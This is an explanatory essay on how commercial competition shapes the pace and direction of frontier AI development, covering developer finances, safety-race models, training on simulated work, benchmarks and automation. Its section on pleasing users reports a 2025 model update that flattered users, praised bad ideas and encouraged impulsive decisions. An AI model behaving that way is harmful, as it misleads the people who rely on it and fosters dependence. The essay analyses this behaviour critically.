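Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of businesses paying the company over $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900.

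Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. In the last quarter of 2025, the company earned about 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned just over two dollars, so customers had begun to pay for the computing power they used and some of the company's later spending. Its operations produced $6.6 billion in cash over nine months, after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025.

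Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) gives a very different figure for those nine months, a net loss of $104 billion. Most of the first-half loss arose because Anthropic had raised money through notes that could turn into shares, and accounting rules counted the notes' rise in value as a cost when the company became more valuable. Tully calculates that Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half, excluding this and other items such as paying staff in shares. Under the ordinary rules, it still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

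OpenAI's sales fall far short of its costs. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026. Its annualised revenue, a short period's revenue extended over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at the 2026 rate of cash use, so it could keep training large models for some time even if sales stopped growing.

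### Spending ahead of sales

Investors let developers buy computing power before customers have paid for it. Anthropic's share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). That valuation is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors paying that price expect much larger sales, and Anthropic will probably need stronger models to achieve them.

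Some of these investors are also suppliers. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, citing CNBC, reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD agreed to put $26 billion into the share sale, nearly a third of the money raised. Anthropic will pay some of that back to them for computing, so their investment is weaker evidence of outside confidence than the total suggests, though it still pays for chips.

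Anthropic has also promised to spend money it has not yet earned. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. That 70%, about $441 billion, equals six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) puts the company's spending commitments at nearly $900 billion, a total that may include other kinds of spending.

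Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contracts, and that two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to keep its models attractive. Its chip contracts also make further training cheaper than it looks. If Anthropic has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them, a training run costs it only what it could have earned by using those chips to serve customers.

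This money has bought a great deal of hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), it estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew faster than chip sales in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit that work better.

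More computing power fairly reliably produces stronger models. Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that developers can judge an investment in advance using "scaling laws", which predict how much a model will improve with more training computation. Sales are harder to predict. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had a poor reception, which was part of the reason for the flat revenue, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini describes. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of the model and recommended a rival for programming, although he praised its ability to operate a computer.

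### Why a short lead makes the next model necessary

When rival models are almost equally good, their makers have to compete on price. Korinek and Vipra looked at a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to the same request. If one model leads another by Δ points, the chance that people prefer its answer is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

In November 2024 OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 Elo points, which gave it only a 55.3% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. Customers can easily switch between products that similar, which pushes prices down towards the cost of running the models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to it. A developer can't recover the cost of training at such prices, so it needs a period when its model is clearly better and it can charge more.

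Let L be the number of months that a new model leads. While it leads, its maker earns m₁ a month above running costs, and once rivals have caught up it earns m₀. If the successor costs F to train, it pays for itself when

L·(m₁ − m₀) > F.

In an invented example, a model earns $1.5 billion a month while it leads and $0.3 billion a month after losing the lead, and a successor costs $4 billion. If the successor leads for five months, it brings in an extra $6 billion, which more than covers its cost. If the developer didn't train it, its monthly earnings would fall by 80%. Its rivals face the same choice, so each release gives them a reason to hurry their own. OpenAI repeatedly updated its models shortly after losing first place on the leaderboard, including when Google overtook it in August 2024.

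An even shorter lead can have the opposite effect. If the successor led for only three months, it would bring in an extra $3.6 billion, less than it cost. The developer might then do better to follow a competitor. Competition therefore encourages new frontier models only while the leader can stay ahead long enough to recover their cost.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this kind of contest a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of one another with no finish line. They also warn that being first may be worth little, because a later company can learn from the leader's research and customers. xAI had a model in the top three 17 months after Elon Musk founded it.

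### A race in which safety costs time

A developer can also save time by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

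Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two firms, A and B, μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither firm knows its own skill level or the other's.

1. Both firms start with complete safety. Each wins half the time, so each expects a value of 0.5.
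2. Firm A cuts its safety to 0.8. It now wins 68% of the time and expects 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.544, while B expects only 0.32.
3. Firm B makes the same cut. Each firm again wins half the time, but there is a 20% chance of disaster, so each expects 0.4.
4. Both keep cutting until s = 0.5. If a firm then cut another 0.01, it would gain 0.01 × 0.5 from winning more often. It would lose the same amount through extra risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it stops.

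The two firms have created a 50% chance of disaster without improving either one's chance of winning, so each firm's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

For any number of teams that don't know their own or others' skill, the final safety level is

s = μ / (e·n),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. A larger μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when one condition at a time changes from the two-firm example.

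| | Nobody's skill is known | Each firm knows only its own skill | Every firm knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five firms | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Skill matters twice as much (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race becomes more dangerous when firms know more about their own and each other's skill. If every firm knows everyone's skill, the leader chooses a safety level in proportion to its lead, so it takes less care when a rival is close. If each firm knows only its own skill, the weak firms take the largest risks. In that case, adding firms can make the race safer if skill matters enough, because a weak firm is less likely to win.

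These percentages describe an imaginary race and are not forecasts. Today's developers can see test scores for their rivals' released models, so the last column is probably the most realistic. The leading scores are often close. But the imaginary race has one winner and no customers, while real companies sell one model after another and can lose customers over an accident.

The model also doesn't include time, so it shows how much safety the winner gives up but not how much sooner the first powerful AI arrives. It is therefore better evidence that rivalry could make development more dangerous than that rivalry speeds up the whole field.

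### When rivals can cooperate

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, treated the same difficulty as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each gains by cutting corners. They gave four names to the possible results for a company:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | a | b |
| **Company cuts corners** | c | d |

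If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it should be careful too when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

In the two-firm example, if each firm can choose only complete safety or a cut to 0.8, a is 0.5, b is 0.32, c is 0.544 and d is 0.4. Cutting corners is therefore better for each firm whatever its rival does. If fines or lost customers made cutting corners cost 0.06, each firm would stay careful if it was more than 56% confident that the other would. At a cost of 0.09, staying careful would be better whatever the rival did.

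Askell and colleagues think drug companies avoid a similar race because regulation, lawsuits and customers already penalize them for unsafe products. Those pressures are weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and the people it harms may not be customers.

Companies can change some of these incentives themselves. In 2018, for instance, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it. If other companies believed such a promise, they would have less to lose by being careful. Repeated dealings also help, since a company that breaks an agreement can expect others to stop cooperating. Enforcement matters too. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than a similar programme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can penalise nuclear operators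 that ignore the inspectors.

Companies that agreed to cooperate on safety could still compete on price and quality. Their agreement might make the race less dangerous without much weakening the link between sales and new models.

### Investors and the end of money

In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), the economist James Miller described a problem with funding AGI. He assumed that a company trying to build AGI would either fail, make its investors rich, or cause money to lose its value, for example by ending scarcity or killing everyone. Investors who care only about their returns can ignore the last possibility, because no other investment would do them any good if it happened.

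A more dangerous plan can be easier to fund if investors consider only the outcomes in which money keeps its value. For example, an investor would refuse a company with a 10% chance of paying $5 for every dollar invested and a 90% chance of paying nothing, because the expected return is 50 cents per dollar. The company could then switch to a plan with the same 10% chance of paying $5, a 5% chance of ordinary failure, and an 85% chance of destroying the value of money. If money keeps its value, the new plan has a two-in-three chance of success, so the investor expects about $3.33 per dollar.

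In MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, the interviewer objects that an investor who wants to stay alive could refuse to fund a potentially deadly AGI project. Miller replies that one investor's refusal would hardly change the danger, since somebody else would supply the money or another company would build the AGI. Each investor considers only the difference their own money makes, which is close to zero. But when thousands of investors reason this way, the danger remains, and the project gets funded partly because everyone assumes it would have been funded anyway.

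Hanson thought Miller's assumptions were extreme. Miller imagined one company building an entire AGI too quickly for anyone to respond, whereas Hanson expected AI to advance in many small steps, with many companies each improving a small part. Miller accepted that past technologies supported Hanson's view but still saw a significant chance of a sudden jump. So far, general models have improved in stages, which has given rivals time to respond.

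Hanson added that most private companies have a controlling owner, who would think about disasters even if stock market investors did not. Anthropic now has public shareholders, but its founders and a trust keep control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one share held by a company of the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while the trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses most of the board. Investors can't easily order the company to move faster, but they can still put pressure on it by refusing to buy new shares, which matters because it has such large bills ahead.

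### Large costs and few developers

Judging by the race models, the number of competitors matters, and rising costs could reduce it. Korinek and Vipra argue that the high cost of pretraining gives an advantage to developers with many customers, especially those that can sell one general model to several industries.

The computation for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million, and another estimate found that such spending had been roughly tripling every year. If that trend had continued, a frontier model would have cost about $3.8 billion by 2026. Few companies can risk that much on a model that may lead for only a few months. *AI monopolies*, an Economic Policy summary of the work that cites these estimates, adds that developers will have growing reasons to combine with the companies that supply their chips and data, or with companies that sell consumer products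 that use AI.

The market has so far become more competitive. In September 2023 OpenAI had a clear technical lead, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had models better than the original GPT-4. The hope of large rewards attracts competitors despite the high cost of entry, but that cost may later rise beyond what most of them can pay.

Market concentration would have mixed effects on the speed of development. A company with a long lead has less reason to hurry and, as Askell and colleagues note, less reason to give up safety. But it could also keep more of its earnings and spend them on larger training runs.

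### What slows the loop down

Rivals can use distillation to copy much of a leading model's skill without paying for the research behind it. In the invented example, if copying shortened the lead from five months to three, the next $4 billion model would no longer earn back its cost. Copying also lowers r, because part of the value of each new model goes to companies that did not pay to develop it. If r fell from 0.6 to 0.4, an extra dollar would lead to total spending of about $1.67 instead of $2.50.

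The size of this drain is uncertain. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation on an "industrial" scale. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed American official calls distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. The official may have reasons to exaggerate its role, and the other two may have reasons to play it down. Copying could also speed up the leaders for a time, since a company that expects rivals to catch up soon has to earn its money quickly.

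Falling prices have a similar double effect, attracting new uses but reducing the revenue from each unit of text. OpenAI cut the price of generating text with its GPT-4 models by 92% in less than 20 months. At the lower price, it would have to sell 12.5 times as much text to earn the same revenue. The developer has to find enough new uses in time to pay its next large bill.

Debt is another weak point, because borrowers have to pay interest whether or not AI sells. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Dina reports that the chipmaker Broadcom sought $60 billion in debt to fund chips for Anthropic. Each extra percentage point of interest on that debt would cost $600 million a year. The Milwaukee Sun reports that investors fear rising rates could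 make debt unaffordable for several data-centre companies.

OpenAI's recent difficulties show how the loop could run backwards. Its sales grew by 50% between the second and third quarters and then stopped growing, leaving annualised revenue about 20% below the company's target. It has struggled to raise $20 billion from investors, even after lowering its valuation. On the day news of its sales spread, shares in the data-centre company CoreWeave fell by 12% and Nvidia's by 8%, though Nvidia had its own problems that week.

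None of this has yet made OpenAI spend less. It expects to use up more cash in 2026 than it had planned, and its reserves give it time to recover. Competitors may also have gained the growth it lost. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and $80 billion in October, according to Sacra. OpenAI and Anthropic may calculate annualised revenue differently, but the contrast suggests that one developer can stall while the market keeps growing. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but if it continued at that rate for a year, its revenue would still more than quadruple.

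Hardware sets a limit that money can't quickly remove. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, and they expected computing power to remain scarce. When factories are working at full capacity, a developer that offers more for chips mostly takes them from another buyer, which speeds up its own work but slows down the other's. High prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but this takes years.

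### Profit, founders' aims and rivalry between states

People may credit commercial competition for progress that had other causes. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 with the stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, long before it had a popular product. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they disagreed with its increasingly commercial direction. Both groups wanted to work on advanced AI before there was much of a market for it.

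OpenAI created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 because it needed outside funding for computing power. Microsoft's first investment was $1 billion, and its profit was reportedly limited to 100 times that sum. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to restructure again after raising $6.6 billion. The founders' aims explain why they started OpenAI, but they could not have paid for models on the present scale without investors who expected a return.

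Those aims may still affect how Anthropic spends its money. The law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit, the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the share sale that this duty could put some investors off. But Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price range, and by early December they were worth 45% more. Investors may have thought that the duty would cost them little, or that fast growth would outweigh it, but we can't tell which from the share price.

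Governments have their own reasons to want strong AI. Miller predicted that military value would lead some countries to pursue AGI even if companies did not. The United States set aside more than $50 billion for its chip industry in 2022, the European Union €43 billion in 2023, and China's latest state fund was worth $47.5 billion. These sums helped build the chip supply, but Anthropic's infrastructure contracts alone are more than ten times as large as any one of them. The comparison is rough because the contracts run for up to a decade, but it suggests that private money now affects the scale of frontier AI more than subsidies do, at least in the United States.

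A cleaner test would need a case in which one motive changed while the others stayed the same, but such cases are rare. American limits on chip exports to China, for example, both raised Chinese developers' costs and made their government more determined.

### What would have happened without competition?

The early history suggests that general models would have appeared even without market pressure. Korinek and Vipra describe OpenAI as the first company to bet on large language models and the leader from 2018 onwards. It built GPT-3 before it faced a serious commercial rival in language models. Korinek and Vipra also report that the computation used to train frontier AI systems grew about fourfold a year over the 15 years to 2024. For most of that time hardly anyone sold access to language models, so competition between chatbot companies can't have started the growth.

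A wealthy supporter or a large technology company could have paid $130 million for a training run out of curiosity. Few would spend billions every year to continue the trend unless they expected sales, so market pressure has probably mattered more since 2023 than before.

A single company with no rivals would have had less reason to replace a model that was selling well. In the invented example, a model with no competitors would keep earning $1.5 billion a month. If a $4 billion successor raised that to $1.7 billion, the company would need 20 months to recover its cost. With rivals about to catch up, the company would recover the cost of the same successor in less than four months. Economists call the weaker incentive of a company without rivals the replacement effect, and it is the best theoretical reason to think that competition has made new models arrive sooner.

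On the other hand, rivals duplicate each other's work. Two companies with 100,000 chips each may train two similar models, while a single company with 200,000 could train one model using twice as much computation. Pooling the chips would probably lead to fewer releases, but each could be a larger step. Comparing release dates alone would therefore exaggerate how much competition speeds up development.

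Without competition, the delay could have been years or only months, depending on how fast a single developer would have expanded. At the historical rate of about 4.1 times a year, training computation grows a hundredfold in a little over three years. The same growth would have taken more than six and a half years if computation had doubled each year, or a little over four if it had tripled. Records of what companies spent under competition don't show which of those slower rates is right.

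## Towards which kinds of AI does market pressure steer developers?

Developers have too few chips and researchers to pursue every idea, so the prospect of sales affects both what they build and how fast they build it. Economists call the study of such choices directed technical change.

### Prices and market size

*Directed Technological Change* (Acemoglu, 2014) gives two reasons why one technology can be more profitable to develop than another. The goods it helps produce may sell at higher prices (the price effect), or it may have a larger market (the market-size effect).

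The two effects can conflict. Suppose inventors can help either of two groups of workers, H and L. If H is the smaller group, its products are scarce and expensive, which attracts inventors, but it also contains fewer customers. In the model in Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the balance depends on σ, which measures how easily one group can replace the other. Other things being equal, the ratio of technology for H to technology for L is proportional to

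(H / L)^(σ − 1).

If H is twice as large as L and σ is 2, inventors produce twice as much technology for H as for L. If σ is 0.5, they produce 0.71 times as much for H as for L, because the high price of L's work outweighs L's small size.

An AI developer faces a similar choice between a coding agent and a tool for a small profession. In an invented example, 10 million programmers would each pay $1,000 a year for a coding agent, while 10,000 ship surveyors would each pay $10,000 for a tool that drafts inspection reports. The coding market is crowded, so the developer expects to win a fifth of the programmers, compared with four-fifths of the surveyors.

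| | Coding agent | Surveyors' tool |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $2 billion | $80 million |
| Left over if each product needs $100 million of training a year | $1.9 billion | −$20 million |
| Left over if adapting a general model costs $10 million a year | $1.99 billion | $70 million |

Even at ten times the price, the surveyors' tool wouldn't bring in enough to cover the cost of expensive training of its own. Adapting a general-purpose model makes the tool profitable, but a developer short of chips would still put programmers first, because each dollar spent on adaptation brings in $200 from programmers and only $8 from surveyors. A smaller company that buys access to the general-purpose model might be willing to build the surveyors' tool.

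Evidence from other industries is mixed. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used changes in the age of the American population to predict which kinds of medicine would gain customers, and found that more new drugs appeared in the growing markets. But *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) found that demand had no positive effect on innovation, though past innovation was strongly associated with later market growth.

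Technical opportunity and customer demand have both shaped language models. OpenAI built GPT-3 before it had many customers, and the internet happened to contain a lot of code for models to learn from. Once models could program, programmers began to pay for them, which gave developers a reason to train the next models on even more programming.

### Training on simulated work

Developers now improve agents largely through reinforcement learning on simulated jobs. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the companies that supply them with these simulations. A typical exercise works like this:

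1. Engineers build an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which the model can click and type.
2. An expert writes a task, such as making a table of revenue by region from raw data.
3. The model attempts the task many times.
4. A grader, usually another program, scores each attempt, and the scores guide the training.

The task has to be difficult but possible, because the model learns by comparing good attempts with bad ones. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is 6%, and most of the computation teaches the model nothing. Some developers drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

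Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to write, and one supplier estimates that training on each uses about $2,400 of computing. Writing 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each and training on them would therefore cost about $34 million. That cost is about the same whether ten thousand or ten million people do that kind of work, so the market-size effect applies strongly.

Developers focused first on coding and mathematics, and their work on office tasks is now growing quickly. Palazzolo reports in *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’* that developers are teaching models to use Salesforce's customer records, Zendesk's support software and Cerner's health records. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, the blogger seanzcai named finance, healthcare and law as the fields in demand in January 2026. One supplier told Barber and Denain that developers concentrate on "what's valuable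 and what is quantifiable".

This work supports its own industry. Mercor, which hires experts to create training material, has annualised revenue of $450 million, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025). SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that developers pay outsiders to copy websites because the work is slow and repetitive. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on simulated environments, far less than it spends on computing.

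A talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) criticises companies that collect problems a model gets wrong, sell them as a difficult benchmark, and then sell data for improving the score. A developer can buy this data and raise its score without making its model much more useful for office work.

### OpenAI's test of office work

OpenAI's GDPval test shows which work developers consider worth measuring. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American output. Within each sector, it selects the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work is digital. This is close to the choice a profit-seeking developer would make under directed technical change. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

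Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take a person seven hours on average, and each results in a product such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. For 220 of them, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model's work was as good or better.

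Patwardhan and colleagues gave the first results, and Fortune (2025) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave later ones.

| Model | Results published | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | October 2025 | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
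| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

This is very fast progress, but a score of 84.9% does not mean that a model can do 84.9% of these jobs. Each task came with complete instructions and all the necessary files, and models did worse when the researchers removed some of that context. The test leaves out conversations with colleagues and work in a company's own software. It also doesn't measure how bad the other 15% was, which matters to a firm that has to pay for mistakes. Two experts judging the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time.

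Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which models can browse the web and use a computer, and rates them by comparing their work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 Elo points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These differences are well within the margin of error. Three companies on two continents have reached almost the same level at the same kind of work, as we would expect if they were pursuing the same customers.

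OpenAI, which created the test, has no model in the top 15. On the previous version, its GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so experts would prefer Astra's work over Sol's only about 44% of the time if they judged as the test does. Artificial Analysis (2026) noticed that Astra took 24 turns per task while Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped too early. But Astra did better than Sol on several other tests of office work, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes special training for professional settings. The lower score on one test doesn't mean that OpenAI lost interest in office workers.

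### Why OpenAI closed Sora

Developers have also given up other products to concentrate on agents. OpenAI's video app Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store soon after its launch in September 2025, but OpenAI decided to close it in March 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power while the company faced growing competition from Anthropic and Google.

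Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had just told staff to focus on business productivity. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership*. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that, the same week, OpenAI stopped trying to handle purchases inside ChatGPT and went back to helping people browse products.

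*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora was losing about $1 million a day and that OpenAI had moved Sora's computing power to a model code-named Spud. Spud became GPT-5.5, which OpenAI built for long tasks with little supervision. Sora's losses, about $365 million a year, were a small part of OpenAI's costs, so they alone are unlikely to have forced OpenAI to drop it. OpenAI probably cared more about freeing the chips, which it could use to win business customers, than about saving the money. The Next Web's report on the launch of GPT-5.5 describes OpenAI's alarm as Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion.

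However, Sora's daily users had already fallen to less than half of their peak of about a million, and copyright holders had objected to its videos. OpenAI might have let a more popular video app keep its chips. It also kept Sora's research team, which is now working on simulations for robotics, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*.

An earlier case is a partial counterexample, because competition made OpenAI defend its largest market first. In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed advertising and agents for shopping and health so that staff could improve ChatGPT. Google's Gemini was then threatening ChatGPT, OpenAI's most popular product. Three months later, OpenAI saw the larger opportunity in coding and office work.

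### AI that helps to build AI

A developer can also be its own customer. A model that speeds up the developer's research can be worth building even if nobody outside the company buys it.

Making AI more efficient can save developers very large sums. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, so making this computing 1% more efficient would save about $190 million a year. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found a better way to divide users' requests among the cores in each chip that runs it, which sped up its output by over 20%. If that meant 20% more output from the same chips, the cost of each token would fall by about 17%.

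According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the share of the company's research computing spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and we don't know whether it had become a large part of the total by July. OpenAI warns that heavier use is not a measure of scientific progress.

OpenAI also tests its models on AI research tasks, including fixing research software and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on these tasks, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028.

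Market pressure encourages developers to build AI that speeds up their own research, for two reasons. A developer with faster research can keep a longer lead over its rivals, and much of the training is useful for products too. An agent that can repair OpenAI's software can also repair a customer's, so OpenAI can recover part of the training cost through sales. Selling to biologists or accountants does less to speed up the next model, so a developer might favour coding even if biologists and accountants would pay slightly more.

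AI research gives developers a reason to want breadth as well as autonomy, because it includes writing code, reading papers, planning experiments and interpreting results. But it does not require one general system. Drexler expected research to use many separate services, and a narrow program that only speeds up chips would also save money.

### Pleasing users and holding their attention

People often prefer flattering answers to helpful ones. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that agreed with users far too readily. It praised bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

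OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. Developers had added a reward based on whether users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If w is the weight on a careful grader's score, an answer's total reward is

w × grader's score + (1 − w) × users' approval.

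Suppose a grader scores an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users score them 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of w = 0.8 on the grader's score and 0.2 on the users' score, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66. At w = 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and the company released it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found the same preference in experiments. People who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering model trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, even though talking to it made them less willing to repair the relationship. A company that measures only short-term satisfaction would have trouble noticing this harm.

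Holding attention is a separate aim, and how much it benefits a company depends on how the company earns money. Suppose each message costs one cent to answer. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 600 messages leaves the company $14, while one who sends 1,200 leaves $8. The company wants subscribers to renew but has no reason to prolong their conversations. If it earned two cents per message from advertising, every extra message would add a cent of profit. OpenAI was still testing advertising in ChatGPT when it closed Sora, so its incentives may change.

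Many people want AI for company and entertainment. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play was far more popular on OpenRouter than many would assume. SpaceDaily reported in December 2025 that Altman planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. But Sacra's *Why Sora failed* says OpenAI halted this "adult mode" in March 2026, leaving the market to rivals such as Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.

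The companion service Character.AI shows that holding users' attention does not guarantee a good business. Its users talk to invented characters, often for a long time. Investors once valued the company at over $1 billion, but it declared bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform, about 3% of its earlier valuation.

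The lawsuits may not have been the only cause of the bankruptcy. Role-play customers tend to use cheap models, and a small company has to compete with chatbots that do many other things. The buyer plans to keep the service running, so the bankruptcy has not removed this kind of product from the market.

### Replacing workers or assisting them

A developer can design AI to take over a worker's tasks or to help the worker do more. *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) argues that companies put too much effort into replacing workers. Automation reduces demand for workers in the tasks it takes over. This loss can be offset if automation raises productivity enough to increase demand for workers elsewhere, or if new technology creates new tasks for people. The paper's main concern is "so-so" automation, which is just good enough to replace someone but barely raises productivity.

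Such automation can be profitable even when it wastes resources. Suppose a firm pays a worker $20 for a task, and the worker's next best job would pay $15 for the same time. A machine that does the task for $19 saves the firm $1. But it uses $19 worth of resources to free labour worth only $15 elsewhere, so the economy loses $4. Taxing wages more heavily than machines can also make wasteful automation profitable.

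In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for evidence of this in American data from 1980 to 2016. They found that automation tended to affect workers who earned more than they could have elsewhere, and estimated that the resulting inefficiency cancelled 60–90% of automation's productivity gains. The data predate modern language models, so the estimate shows that the problem can be large, but not that it will be as large for AI.

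The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that machines designed to imitate people become substitutes for them, which weakens workers' power to bargain for a share of the gains. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can imitate a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation sets too low a goal. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, people would have had plenty of pottery and tunics but no vaccines or aeroplanes.

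The market-size effect helps explain why developers are drawn to replacing workers. If a worker costs $100,000 a year, a tool that saves a fifth of the worker's time is worth at most about $20,000 a year to the employer, while a full substitute could be worth $100,000. Developers can also use wage statistics to estimate the size of the market for replacing workers, but nobody publishes statistics on the market for work that people can't yet do.

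GDPval fits Brynjolfsson's description, since a model scores well by matching a professional's work. But Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated that experts could save time and money by trying the model first and redoing any poor work. A developer can use the same test to improve either an assistant for professionals or a replacement for them.

Businesses tend to hand whole tasks to AI. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that 77% of businesses' use of Claude through their own software followed this pattern, compared with about half of use in the Claude app. But a programmer who hands over ten tasks a day may still have a job and get more done.

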